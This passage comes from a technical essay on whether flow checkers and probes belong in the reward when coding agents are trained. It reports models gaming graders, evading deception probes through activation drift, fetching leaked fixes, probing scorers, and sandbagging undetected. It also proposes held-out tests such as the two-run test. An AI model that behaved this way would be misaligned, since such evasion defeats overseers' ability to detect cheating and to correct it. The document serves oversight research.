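Ordinary reinforcement learning follows the first sum, which changes how likely the model is to write each response. The second sum would change the probe's score for the same response, but it affects the update only if the developer sends the training signal back through the probe.

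*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, also trained models against deception probes. Wong and colleagues report that this produced both honest models and models that evaded the probe, whether the researchers used a penalty or trained directly through the probe. Wong and colleagues found that a penalty alone was enough to cause drift, and they present this as contrary to the *Atlas*.

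Differences between the experiments may explain the disagreement. According to Wong and colleagues, the *Atlas* had to prime its models to cheat, while theirs learned to cheat without priming. They also found that their models first exploited the probe's existing errors and developed drift only after cheating had become common. Measuring only at the end of training would miss that order.

Activations change during any training, so drift alone doesn't show that the model responded to the penalty. Two results suggest that the penalty did cause the drift, at least in this model, though the equation doesn't explain how. The drift was strongest in the layer that the probe read, weaker in a nearby layer, absent in an early one and slightly reversed in later ones. It also disappeared when the researchers replaced the penalty with screening.

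Drift can also occur without any cheating. In one run, a probe with a low threshold flagged about 60 per cent of responses at the start, all of them false alarms. By the end it flagged almost none, and the model never learned to cheat. Although the run looked successful, the trained model's cheating detection had weakened: the probe caught only 48 per cent of cheating programs from other runs, down from 89 per cent before training.

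### What carries over to flow checkers

A flow checker analyses code, not the model's activations, so it gives the same program the same verdict however much training changes the model. But a model can also evade a detector by changing the text it writes, and this is still possible with a flow checker. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, the detector always used the original model's activations, so the trained model could not evade it by changing its own. When the detector caught less than about 70 per cent of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning still gave deceptive responses more than 85 per cent of the time.

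The same experiment produced honest models when the detector was more accurate or the KL penalty was stronger. This is encouraging for flow checkers, but part of the protection may not carry over. The detector helped label a set of examples, and a second model learned from those labels how to assign rewards during training. When the detector caught about 90 per cent of lies, the trained models seem to have been honest because the second model did not learn from the few lies that the detector missed. A flow checker that scores each attempt directly would not have this protection.

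Models trained by a different method, direct preference optimisation, lied less than 25 per cent of the time at realistic detection rates. These models learn from fixed pairs of responses, so unlike a coding agent in reinforcement learning, they have little opportunity to try different lies and see which work.

A flow checker's errors are repeatable, and in this respect it is more like the real detectors than the simulated ones. Egashira and colleagues list static code checkers among the verifiers whose errors a model may learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe a fixed checker for logic puzzles that tested only a program's predicted labels. The trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them, in one case on up to 74 per cent of hard tasks.

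But repeatable errors don't always lead to exploitation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the incomplete programming tests described earlier inflated the training reward without harming held-out accuracy. Repeatability also helps the developer, who can reproduce a missed flow, correct the rule and run it on every stored program.

The way a response presents its code can mislead judges, but a flow checker ignores any text that doesn't run. Much of the evasion that Wong and colleagues saw against judges should therefore fail against a flow checker. Language models that check answers differ in a similar way. Gupta and Joshi report that, in up to 77.9 per cent of cases, simple patterns fooled verifiers that write out their verdict, while those that only output a score remained reliable.

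To evade a flow checker, a model has to change how the program handles data and still deliver the stolen answer. Such a change is probably harder for the model to discover than a change in presentation, though neither the security experiments nor the ones with judges and probes measured the difference. The change also leaves evidence in the program, where a two-run test may find it later.

In the lie-detector experiment, many evasive lies scored higher than honest responses but just below the threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught them, with more false alarms. A yes-or-no flow checker has no threshold to lower. The nearest equivalent is to rerun it with stricter rules, for example with implicit-flow tracking turned on.

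The results with held-out judges are a reason not to rely on a second checker of the same kind. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges had errors that overlapped so much that the nine were equivalent to about two independent votes. Two static analysers may also miss the same flows if they make the same assumptions about files or library functions. A two-run test doesn't depend on the analysers' label rules, so its errors should overlap less with theirs.

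The biggest advantage of a flow checker is that it can be sound for part of a language. If the developer accepts only programs from that part, training cannot produce a forbidden flow that the checker misses within its model of execution. No probe or judge in these experiments had a similar guarantee.

The guarantee still depends on a correct policy. Gupta and Joshi note the same limit for formal proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proof checker can verify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement describes the intended problem.

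## What developers report from production training

Developers train commercial models on far more tasks than Wong and colleagues used, and many of those tasks involve whole software projects. The developers' reports show what kinds of cheating occur at that scale, but they are weaker evidence about causes, because developers rarely train the same large model with and without a safeguard to measure its effect.

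### Answers left within reach

Many training tasks for coding agents come from real software projects. The model's developer takes a project as it stood before somebody fixed a bug, describes the bug to the agent, and runs hidden tests on the agent's repair. But copies of the original fix may remain in the project's version history, in compiled files or on the public site that hosts the project.

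*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 training environments (the files, tools and tests that make up a task) gave the model some form of the reference answer. Most of these leaks came through feedback, such as error messages meant to help the model try again. In one dataset, every failed submission returned the name of each hidden test and whether it had passed. The developers reduced the feedback to correctness, scores and counts. A flow checker would not have caught these leaks if its policy treated everything the grader returned as declassified.

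Models use existing solutions when they find them. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models retrieved fixes from a project's history, copied finished code from a build directory and recovered missing functions from a second copy of the source. They did this during training and on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench. A higher benchmark score may therefore reflect better searching instead of better programming.

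Some of this cheating involves no copied text. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that looked up the original solution in public discussions or linked changes, then used it to guide their own repair. The information passes through the model before it reaches the patch, so a checker couldn't track it without causing the label creep described earlier.

OpenAI reports that in the training run Baker and colleagues monitored, the agent discovered two hacks that affected nearly all the training environments.

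Rates of cheating differ widely between finished models. The startup Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that, among the models tested, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the evaluation in 0.8 per cent of cases, two Claude models in 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The models differ in too many ways for these figures to show which training methods worked, and the figures include only cheating that Gray Swan's tests could detect.

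### Interest in the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research examined the agents' records and concluded that about 700 agents took part (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the automated scorer worked, with stealing answer keys less important.

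Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the set-up. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got their answers. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed clear interest in altering the record of their actions.

A flow checker performs the kind of check these agents expected. Their response suggests that some models will look for ways to make a forbidden answer appear legitimate when they believe somebody is checking where it came from. But the incident happened during an evaluation, so it doesn't show what a penalty would have taught them. The scorer's code and the records of other runs are worth protecting along with the answer file, because the incident shows that they can also help an agent cheat. A checker won't follow data from either unless its policy lists them as sources.

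To test what flawed environments teach a model, Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst ones it could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, often cheated on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the regular model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. But when Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, it did things it had refused to do before. A developer who tests a model only in ordinary conversations could therefore miss habits it learned in training.

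### Blocking access to reference solutions

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) has the clearest account of a blocking rule in large-scale training. The model has 80 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the team removed the usual traces of future fixes from each project, including its links to the online original. Later in training, agents began trying to restore those links or download the project again.

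The agents needed network access to install packages and read documentation, so the team left it on. When a tool call matched a simple pattern for fetching a code repository, the team blocked it and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After improving the rule, the team inspected trajectories (the full records of attempts) by hand and concluded that the cheating was "effectively eliminated".

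Without the blocker, agents learned to use various commands to retrieve the answers as they became more capable. During training with the blocker, the average number of turns an agent took rose from 50 to 130. The Qwen Team interprets this as a growing ability to do long coding tasks. That is plausible, since an agent that can't fetch the fix has to work it out, but failed searches for another copy of the fix would also raise the average.

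The comparison supports the claim that the rule changed behaviour, but the evidence that it eliminated cheating is weaker. Someone reading trajectories by hand finds only the methods they recognise. The rule also matches the text of a command rather than tracking where the data goes, so it doesn't detect answers that reach the agent by other means.

For OpenSWE, one of the datasets in *Avalon-M1*, the developers removed the revealing history from the projects. An audit then found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions, or 36 per cent, fetched the project or the original fix from its public host. *Avalon-M1* describes this as a common pattern, in which closing one route often shifted the cheating to another. These agents had found another way to reach the answer, but nothing suggests that they had learned to launder it by changing how their code handled it to get past an analysis.

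Network isolation closes this route more reliably than a list of forbidden commands. In *MiMo-V2.6*, the developers isolate each container, the sealed workspace in which an agent runs, and keep only the history up to the starting point of the task. They then run a "hack agent" to look for remaining leaks, fix what it finds and run it again. With isolation, the developer must supply every package and document the agent legitimately needs. The developers also added alignment examples to an earlier stage of training after noticing a tendency to cheat. Such examples could lower the starting probability of cheating in the earlier calculation, while isolation removes some of the opportunities.

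*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check on submitted code that affects the reward. The developers graded each patch in a separate environment, so changes the agent made to its own workspace could not affect the grader. If a patch passed the tests, a language-model judge examined the code and the grader for signs of cheating. Submissions that the judge classed as successful hacks received no reward.

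This penalty equals the whole reward and carries the risk that Wong and colleagues found with judges. The Beam developers also looked for suspicious solutions across groups of rollouts, including cases where nearly identical patches received different grades. This could expose some of the judge's mistakes. But they used these analyses to diagnose problems with their tasks, so the analyses were not a fully held-out check.

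### Reasoning that graders read by accident

The blocking rules and the Beam judge were deliberate. At OpenAI and Anthropic, models' reasoning also entered the reward process by mistake.

OpenAI uses monitors that read a model's chain of thought (CoT) for signs of cheating. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on this reasoning so that it stays informative. But in some training runs, the language models that graded rollouts could read the chain of thought. OpenAI discovered this after it built a system to detect such exposure automatically and scanned earlier runs. It described the results in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*.

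Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports how often graders could see a model's reasoning during training. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, a similar error exposed the reasoning in 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A grader that could see the reasoning may still have ignored it.

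Outsiders had not been able to tell that graders at OpenAI had read models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had praised OpenAI for apparently preventing this kind of training, and noted that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. Evidently, a model's reasoning can be candid even when graders have read it.

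OpenAI tested for damage in three ways. One was to compare the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that could not. This is close to a two-run test on the grader, with the reasoning as the protected input and the reward as the output. But graders are noisy, and two that can't see the reasoning may disagree because of small differences in their prompts. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning affected scores no more than changing the prompt did.

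The second test used a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI also ran separate experiments in which it deliberately let the reasoning influence the reward. Various amounts of this training did not change the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured. In all but one experiment, the reasoning influenced the reward for more samples than in any of the affected released models.

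Redwood Research considered this moderately strong evidence against a large effect. The reviewer estimated that it removed 80 per cent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. But all three tests could have missed a small effect. If graders with different prompts disagree 3 per cent of the time, as the reviewer suggests they might, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changes 1 per cent of the scores.

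An effect on rare statements would be even harder to find. In the review's hypothetical example, a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1 per cent of the affected trajectories and gets a lower score each time. In a million trajectories, the affected grader would score 15,000, and 15 of those would contain such a statement. (The review's figure for this combined share is ten times too high.) The model might learn to leave these statements out while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The overall comparison of graders and the monitorability score would barely change.

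The monitorability score is poorly suited to rare behaviour. When a test changes the model's prompt, Guan and colleagues report the result only if the change has a positive effect on at least 10 per cent of the problems. Before they introduced a stricter filter, monitorability on one test appeared to fall late in a training run because the model had almost stopped producing the behaviour and the score was mostly measuring noise.

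Fifteen trajectories in a million could still matter because a frontier training run can be very large. The reviewer guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's run might have included ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning influenced the score in 1 per cent of affected trajectories, up to 1.5 billion tokens would have been under some pressure. OpenAI's experiments used more affected samples than the real runs, but they tested other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. A habit of admitting bad intentions might disappear faster or more slowly.

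The reviewer estimated a roughly 3 per cent chance that training had suppressed such admissions. He thought other influences might matter more, including training on outputs that also affects the reasoning, and training new models on text written by older ones. His assessment relies partly on trusting OpenAI, which added important details after seeing a draft of the review but did not share the evidence for every claim.

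The same accident could happen with a flow checker. Suppose a developer runs one on every rollout as a held-out check and logs its warnings. If a language-model grader reads the full record of the rollout, including the log, it may score flagged attempts lower. The checker would then affect the reward even though nobody added a penalty for its warnings.

The developer can treat this as another information-flow problem, with the checker's verdict as the source and the reward as the sink. One test is to grade the same rollout with and without a warning in the log, repeating this enough to average out the grader's noise. Planting the warning avoids the problem of rare cases because every pair tests the effect. Removing the log from the grader's input is simpler, but the grader may need other parts of the log to judge whether the agent's program worked.

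### What graders may see

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This recommendation for reinforcement learning doesn't establish that every earlier run followed the rule.

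OpenAI's guidelines keep a model's reasoning out of the reward, but they recommend tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their training environments. A grader that can't read the reasoning has to recognise cheating from the model's actions and outputs, including its code.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected and sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid coded messages in its reasoning.

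The overview attributes its concerns about evasion largely to these adversarial tests, but the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports decreases in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models.

Nobody outside OpenAI can determine from these results whether grading contributed to the fall. The architecture is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a word. The experts it interviewed were mainly worried that other companies would take the technique further, and did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026)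 mentions reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the company deliberately limited how visible Astra's reasoning was to improve its capabilities.

Lower monitorability also makes one of Astra's better results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment. It may be, but the monitors may also have missed more misbehaviour, especially if they relied on the model's reasoning. Flags based on the model's actions would be less affected.

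By November 2026, OpenAI was evaluating monitorability during training as well as before deployment, and a model needed a safety review before it could move to the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also argues that frontier models should be trained without live internet access, mainly to contain them. Isolation should also stop agents from looking up published fixes, which the Qwen Team tried to prevent with its blocking rule.

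OpenAI's rule about graders covers reasoning, and none of the developers discussed here appears to have adopted an equivalent rule for code or flow analysis. The Beam developers did the opposite by letting a judge that evaluated submitted code set the reward to zero.

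## How to tell fewer forbidden flows from flows that have become invisible

To tell whether a penalty has stopped a model from using the protected answer file or taught it to hide the flow from the checker, a developer needs to know how many submissions depend on the file, including those the checker doesn't flag.

In this invented example, a developer gives a model the same 1,000 tasks before and after training with a penalty. Each time, the developer counts the programs the checker flags and, separately, the dependent programs, whose answers change when the protected data changes.

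| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 10 |
| Dependent | 220 | 130 |
| Dependent but not flagged | 20 | 120 |
| Share of dependent programs missed | 9% | 92% |

The last two rows assume that every flag is correct. Flags fall by 95 per cent, but real dependence falls by only 41 per cent. Training did reduce copying, but by much less than the drop in flags suggests.

The miss rate can also mislead, because it can rise even when the model hides nothing new. Suppose the penalty had removed 190 of the flagged programs and none of the 20 unflagged ones. The checker would then miss 20 of the remaining 30 dependent programs, or 67 per cent. The rise from 20 to 120 unflagged programs is better evidence of laundering, but copying of every kind may spread during training, so the developer also needs a run without the checker for comparison.

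### Running the same program twice

The two-run test can supply the count of dependent programs. It has four steps:

1. Freeze the submitted program, along with its other files and library versions.
2. Run it with the real answer file and record what it submits.
3. Reset the environment, replace the file with a plausible alternative, and run the program again with the same task and random seed.
4. Compare the two submissions.

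In code, the test is short:

```python
def depends_on_file(program, task, real, altered, seed):
    a = run(program, task, file=real, grader_key=real, seed=seed)
    b = run(program, task, file=altered, grader_key=real, seed=seed)
    return a != b
```

Here `file` is the copy the program can read, and `grader_key` is the grader's separate copy, which stays the same in both runs.

Computer scientists call the underlying idea self-composition. In *Secure information flow by self-composition*, Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011) combine a program with a renamed copy of itself, which turns a question about two runs into a question about one larger program. Ordinary verification tools, which can normally reason about only one run at a time (*Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification*, 2009), can then try to answer it.

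The two-run test doesn't trace the information's route, so it detects a difference in the submissions whether the information passed through a branch, an encoding or a second process. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) proves that a system violates noninterference exactly when the protected input can have a causal effect on the public output while the other inputs stay fixed. The test is therefore a small controlled experiment in which the file's contents are the treatment.

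*LDX* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that works this way. The tool runs a second copy of a program alongside the first, changes the protected input and compares the outputs. Two taint trackers found only 31.47 and 20 per cent of the leaks and attacks that LDX found. These percentages are measured against LDX's own detections, so they leave out any cases that all three tools missed. LDX slowed programs by only about 6 per cent when the second copy had its own processor.

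*Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) describes a version of secure multi-execution that prevents leaks by running a program once for each level of secrecy. The run that produces public output receives a default value in place of any secret, so its output can't depend on the secret. If the program already satisfies a strict form of noninterference and finishes normally, its output stays the same. A change in the output therefore reveals a flow, much as in the two-run test.

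A developer could apply this to training by grading only what the program submits when run with a dummy answer file. Copying the answers would then earn no reward, but the dummy run would become part of the reward and could no longer serve as a held-out check.

### Choosing the replacement

The test can detect a flow only if the replacement changes the submission. *HyperGI* (2021) gives the example of a program that classifies a triangle from one secret side and two public sides, of lengths 3 and 4. Secret lengths of 5 and 6 both make the triangle scalene, so comparing them shows no difference. Comparing 5 with 3 shows a difference, because a secret length of 3 makes the triangle isosceles.

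Suppose a program submits 0 if the first expected answer is even and 1 if it is odd. If that answer is replaced at random, the new one has about a 50 per cent chance of having the same parity, in which case the output doesn't change and the test misses the flow. With ten independent replacements, the chance of missing it every time is about one in a thousand. Kwon and colleagues call a dependence weak when many secret values give the same output, and consider it hard for an attacker to exploit, but one leaked bit is enough to reveal the answer to a yes-or-no task.

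*NIFuzz* (2025), a tool that searches for leaks with automatically generated inputs, fills secret memory with two patterns that differ in every bit. Replacing an answer file takes more care. If the replacement is random characters, a program that only checks the file's format may crash, and the test will report a harmless dependence. A better replacement keeps the number, format and range of the answers but changes every value. The choice of replacement is also a policy decision, because the test can't detect the use of anything the two files share. If both contain twelve answers, a program can use that number without failing the test.

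The test also doesn't cover branches that neither run triggers. Blackwell, Becker and Clark (2023) address this in *Hyperfuzzing* with LeakFuzzer, which generates many public inputs and secrets and compares pairs of runs. They tried it on ten C and C++ programs with known leaks, the largest with more than 900,000 lines. Over twenty 24-hour attempts per program, LeakFuzzer found every leak at least once, though not in every attempt. The fuzzer it is based on, with either of two standard error detectors, found leaks in three programs, and a model checker found them in two.

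The developer may not need such a long search for a graded programming task. A flow can raise the reward only if it changes an answer that the grader checks, so both runs should cover every input the grader uses. A branch that stays inactive on all of those inputs doesn't raise the reward in training, but it still matters if somebody later uses the program on other inputs.

### Noise and permitted releases

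A program may submit different answers because of a random number, the time of day or the order in which two processes finish. A fixed seed controls only the random numbers. LDX goes further by giving the second copy the operating system's results from the first whenever both make the same request. Kwon and colleagues warn that unprotected access to shared memory can still cause false alarms.

As a simple safeguard, the developer can run the program a third time, with the real file again. If the two runs with the real file differ, the developer needs more repetitions before attributing a difference in the altered run to the file. Tschantz and colleagues describe an earlier study of Google's advertising that used this approach. The researchers posed as the same user twice to measure how much the adverts varied when the profile stayed the same, then changed the profile.

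A two-run test can also flag permitted releases. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* shows that self-composition flags an ordinary password checker because its reply depends on the password. Likewise, if the grader also used the altered file, the two-run test would flag an honest program that revises its answer after a failed test. The code above avoids this by always giving the grader the real key, so the same submission gets the same grade in both runs and only direct use of the readable file can cause a difference.

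This arrangement requires two separate copies of the answers. If the agent runs a project's tests itself, the developer must send those calls to a protected test runner or replay the recorded results. Replay works only as long as the second run makes the same requests as the first.

Because the grader's replies stay the same, the test can't detect a program that reconstructs the answers from hundreds of pass-or-fail results, so the developer has to count the calls to the grader separately. Barthe and colleagues extend self-composition, one of the two methods underlying the test, to cover permitted releases (declassification). Rafnsson and Sabelfeld do the same for the other method, multi-execution, in *Secure Multi-Execution*.

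### Answers the model read before it wrote the program

Suppose an agent opens the answer file, reads that the answer is 255 and writes a program containing only `submit(255)`. The frozen program never opens the file, so it submits 255 in both runs and passes the test. The flow happened earlier, when the agent read the file and chose what to write.

To detect a flow that passes through the agent itself, the developer has to restart the agent from a point before it read the file and give it an altered file. This takes repeated runs because a language model can produce different programs from the same input. Suppose the developer runs the agent ten times on one task, using the real file in five randomly chosen runs and the altered file in the others. The agent submits the right answer in all five runs with the real file and in none of the others. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five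 in 252 ways, and only one of them puts all five right answers with the real file. If the file had no effect, the probability of getting this division by chance would be about 0.4 per cent.

This is a permutation test, which Tschantz and colleagues recommend because it makes no assumptions about how the system works inside. They also explain why an outsider who can't reset a system can never be certain of its flows. A developer can reset an agent's files, but may not be able to reproduce the model's choices exactly.

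Ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would take 10,000 rollouts, about a tenth as many as one of Wong and colleagues' training runs. A developer could therefore test every frozen program but rerun the agent on only a sample of tasks. Comparing overall pass rates with the real and altered files would also show roughly how much of the model's success depends on the file.

Planting a wrong answer can make some cases obvious. Tschantz and colleagues compare information-flow experiments with the false streets mapmakers draw to catch copying. If the altered file gives the answer as 417 and the agent submits 417, the agent very probably copied it, unless 417 is a common mistake. This method misses an agent that changes the number before submitting it. It also misses an agent that solves the task, notices that the planted answer is wrong and submits its own, though that agent didn't need the file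 to get the reward.

Neither kind of rerun can detect answers that the model memorised in earlier training, because those answers no longer come from the file. For these cases, the developer needs new tasks whose solutions did not exist when the model was trained.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a developer tests 300 submissions from the trained model and finds no dependence. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of finding no cases in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

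p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

At 95 per cent confidence, up to about 1 per cent of submissions may still depend on the file, which would be about 1,000 programs over 100,000 rollouts. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean trials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the test detects every dependent program. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks provide less information than one attempt at each of 300, because a model may treat a task the same way each time. If the test catches only 80 per cent of dependent programs, the limit rises from 1 to about 1.25 per cent.

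Testing more programs from one model is also little help in predicting whether another training run would turn out the same way. If a developer trains ten models with different random seeds and none learns to launder flows, the chance of laundering in a new run could still be as high as 26 per cent. With three seeds, the number Le and colleagues used for each reward, it could be as high as 63 per cent.

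### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would train the same starting model on the same tasks under several conditions, each with several seeds.

| Condition | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| No checker | Measures how far copying spreads without a penalty |
| Penalty from the flow checker | Tests the method in question |
| Screening with the flow checker | Tests whether dropping flagged rollouts avoids the problem |
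| Penalty from a checker with random errors | Matches the accuracy but has no pattern of errors to learn |
| No readable answer file | Measures what the model can learn without copying |

Wong and colleagues ran all of these comparisons with judges and probes, using a replaceable grader instead of an answer file. None of the flow-checker studies described earlier ran all of them.

The random-error checker should match the real one's rates of both missed flows and false alarms at the start of training, not just its overall accuracy, because the two kinds of error affect the reward differently. The random-error checker also needs a correct label for every training rollout before it adds errors. If the two-run test supplies those labels, it is part of the reward in that condition and can't be the held-out check there. The developer could use frozen-program tests for the labels and rerun whole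 agents for the final measurement, although the two methods share some blind spots.

After training, the developer runs the real flow checker and the held-out measurements on models from every condition. The answer file should also be removed for one set of tasks, to test how many the model can solve honestly. These invented results per 1,000 tasks show how the same ten flags could have three different meanings:

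| Model | Flagged | Dependent but not flagged | Solved without the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 20 | 350 |
| Real improvement | 10 | 20 | 600 |
| Laundering | 10 | 120 | 350 |
| Loss of capability | 10 | 5 | 50 |

A model that has really improved copies less and solves more tasks itself. A model that has lost capability also copies less, but it has mostly stopped solving tasks. Wong and colleagues set their threshold for giving up at half the starting model's share of correct answers, and that threshold would work here too.

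Evidence for laundering also depends on comparison with the other conditions. Suppose that training without a checker produces 900 dependent programs, of which the real checker would miss 100 (11 per cent). The penalised model produces 130, of which the checker misses 120 (92 per cent). The number of missed flows is similar but their share is much higher, so the penalty has mainly removed flows that the checker could detect. If training with the random-error checker leaves only 15 missed flows, the real checker's repeatable errors probably explain most of the other 105.

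Finding few unflagged flows in every condition would be evidence against laundering. If flags also fell by 95 per cent when the reward included no checker, the penalty probably did not cause the fall. A real experiment may well give a mixed result, as in the first example, where the model copied less often but hid more of the copying it still did.

Measuring flagged and unflagged copying at intervals during training would show when each changed. If flagged copying falls first and unflagged copying then rises, the model may be replacing one with the other.

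A second checker of a different design can help explain the results. The two-run test shows that an answer depends on the file, but not how the information travelled. A dynamic tracker that follows labels between processes might identify the route. A second static analyser would help less, because it may miss the same flows as the first.

People should then review a sample from each combination of verdicts, including programs that neither method flagged. Otherwise they could find false alarms but not flows that both methods missed. Two reviewers should judge each program independently, without knowing which condition produced it. They should answer a narrow question, such as whether the submitted answer came from the file, because they would disagree more about whether the code is acceptable.

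### Why the developer should not keep choosing models with the test

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. If they run the two-run test on all of them and release the one with the lowest rate of dependence, the measured rate will be too low, even if no training update used the test.

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, all with a true rate of 5 per cent, and tests each on a separate sample of 200 tasks. The checkpoints will average about ten dependent programs each, but the lowest count will typically be about five. If the developer chooses that checkpoint because of its low count, the reported rate will be about 2.5 per cent, half the true rate. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new tasks would correct this error.

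New tasks don't correct for the test's blind spots. Suppose one checkpoint writes programs that read the answers from the file when they run, and another copies the answers into its programs as constants, as in `submit(255)`. The frozen-program test detects only the first kind, so a developer who selects on its results will prefer the second checkpoint. If training continues from that checkpoint and the developer selects again, the process optimises the model against the test. This applies much less pressure than a penalty on every rollout, but the pressure accumulates with each selection.

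The developer can avoid most of this by deciding in advance how to choose the checkpoint, for example by its score on honest tasks, and then running the held-out test only on the chosen model. The developer can still test other checkpoints for research if the results don't affect which one is released.

A bad result should still be able to stop a release. But if the developer changes the training in response and repeats the same test until the model passes, the test becomes part of the selection process. The developer therefore needs to evaluate the next model on new tasks and, where possible, with a test that has different blind spots.

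## Whether flow checkers should be kept out of the reward

A developer can use a flow checker to train a model or to test what it has learned. Using one checker for both is risky, because a model trained to avoid flags will produce few of them whether or not it still copies answers. Some writers conclude that developers should never train against a detector they rely on for evidence. Others object that if the detector is left out of the reward, the model keeps earning reward for every answer it copies.

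### The case for keeping the checker out

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the strictest rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. A developer may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the technique that reveals the method. Training on that technique teaches the model to defeat it, so it stops working when the developer needs it most.

It isn't obvious how this rule applies to submitted code. A program is the model's output, but it is also the model's method of getting its answers, and a flow checker analyses the method. John Wentworth's position is clearer because, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he opposes optimising even against detectors of bad outputs. He says this rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a narrower norm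 of not training a model's reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises an argument by Matt MacDermott that quantifies the loss. Suppose only 10 per cent of the training methods on a developer's list produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer tests each finished model and discards the failures, a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

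Suppose the developer penalises models for failing the test, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass. Training produces that change, so nearly every model passes, but the share of aligned models stays near 10 per cent.

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 10 solve their tasks honestly and 90 copy from the protected answer file. The developer runs the checker on a sample of each model's submissions and rejects any model with too many flags. Of the 90 copying models, 81 use routes that the checker flags and 9 use routes that it misses. False alarms also eliminate 1 honest model, so 9 honest models and 9 copying models remain. If the developer instead trains against the checker, and the 81 switch to unflagged routes, all 90 copying models pass.

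These error rates are per model, not per program. Checking ten times as many submissions from each model would not catch the last nine models, because the checker always misses the route they use.

Selection is much less useful with a weak test. If 1 per cent of candidate models are honest, and an honest model is only twice as likely to pass as a copying one, selection raises the honest share to about 2 per cent. A flow checker would be this weak if it missed the routes used by about half of the copying models, and keeping it out of the reward would then preserve very little evidence.

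The 50 per cent figure also assumes that the candidates are independent. But if a developer trains them all on the same leaky tasks, perhaps all of them will copy or none will. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that they are all honest and a 90 per cent chance that they all copy, and that the test's errors are random. If the first model passes, the chance that it is honest is still 50 per cent. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the chance returns to 10 per cent. A developer who reports the pass but not the earlier failures therefore overstates the evidence.

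### The case for training on it

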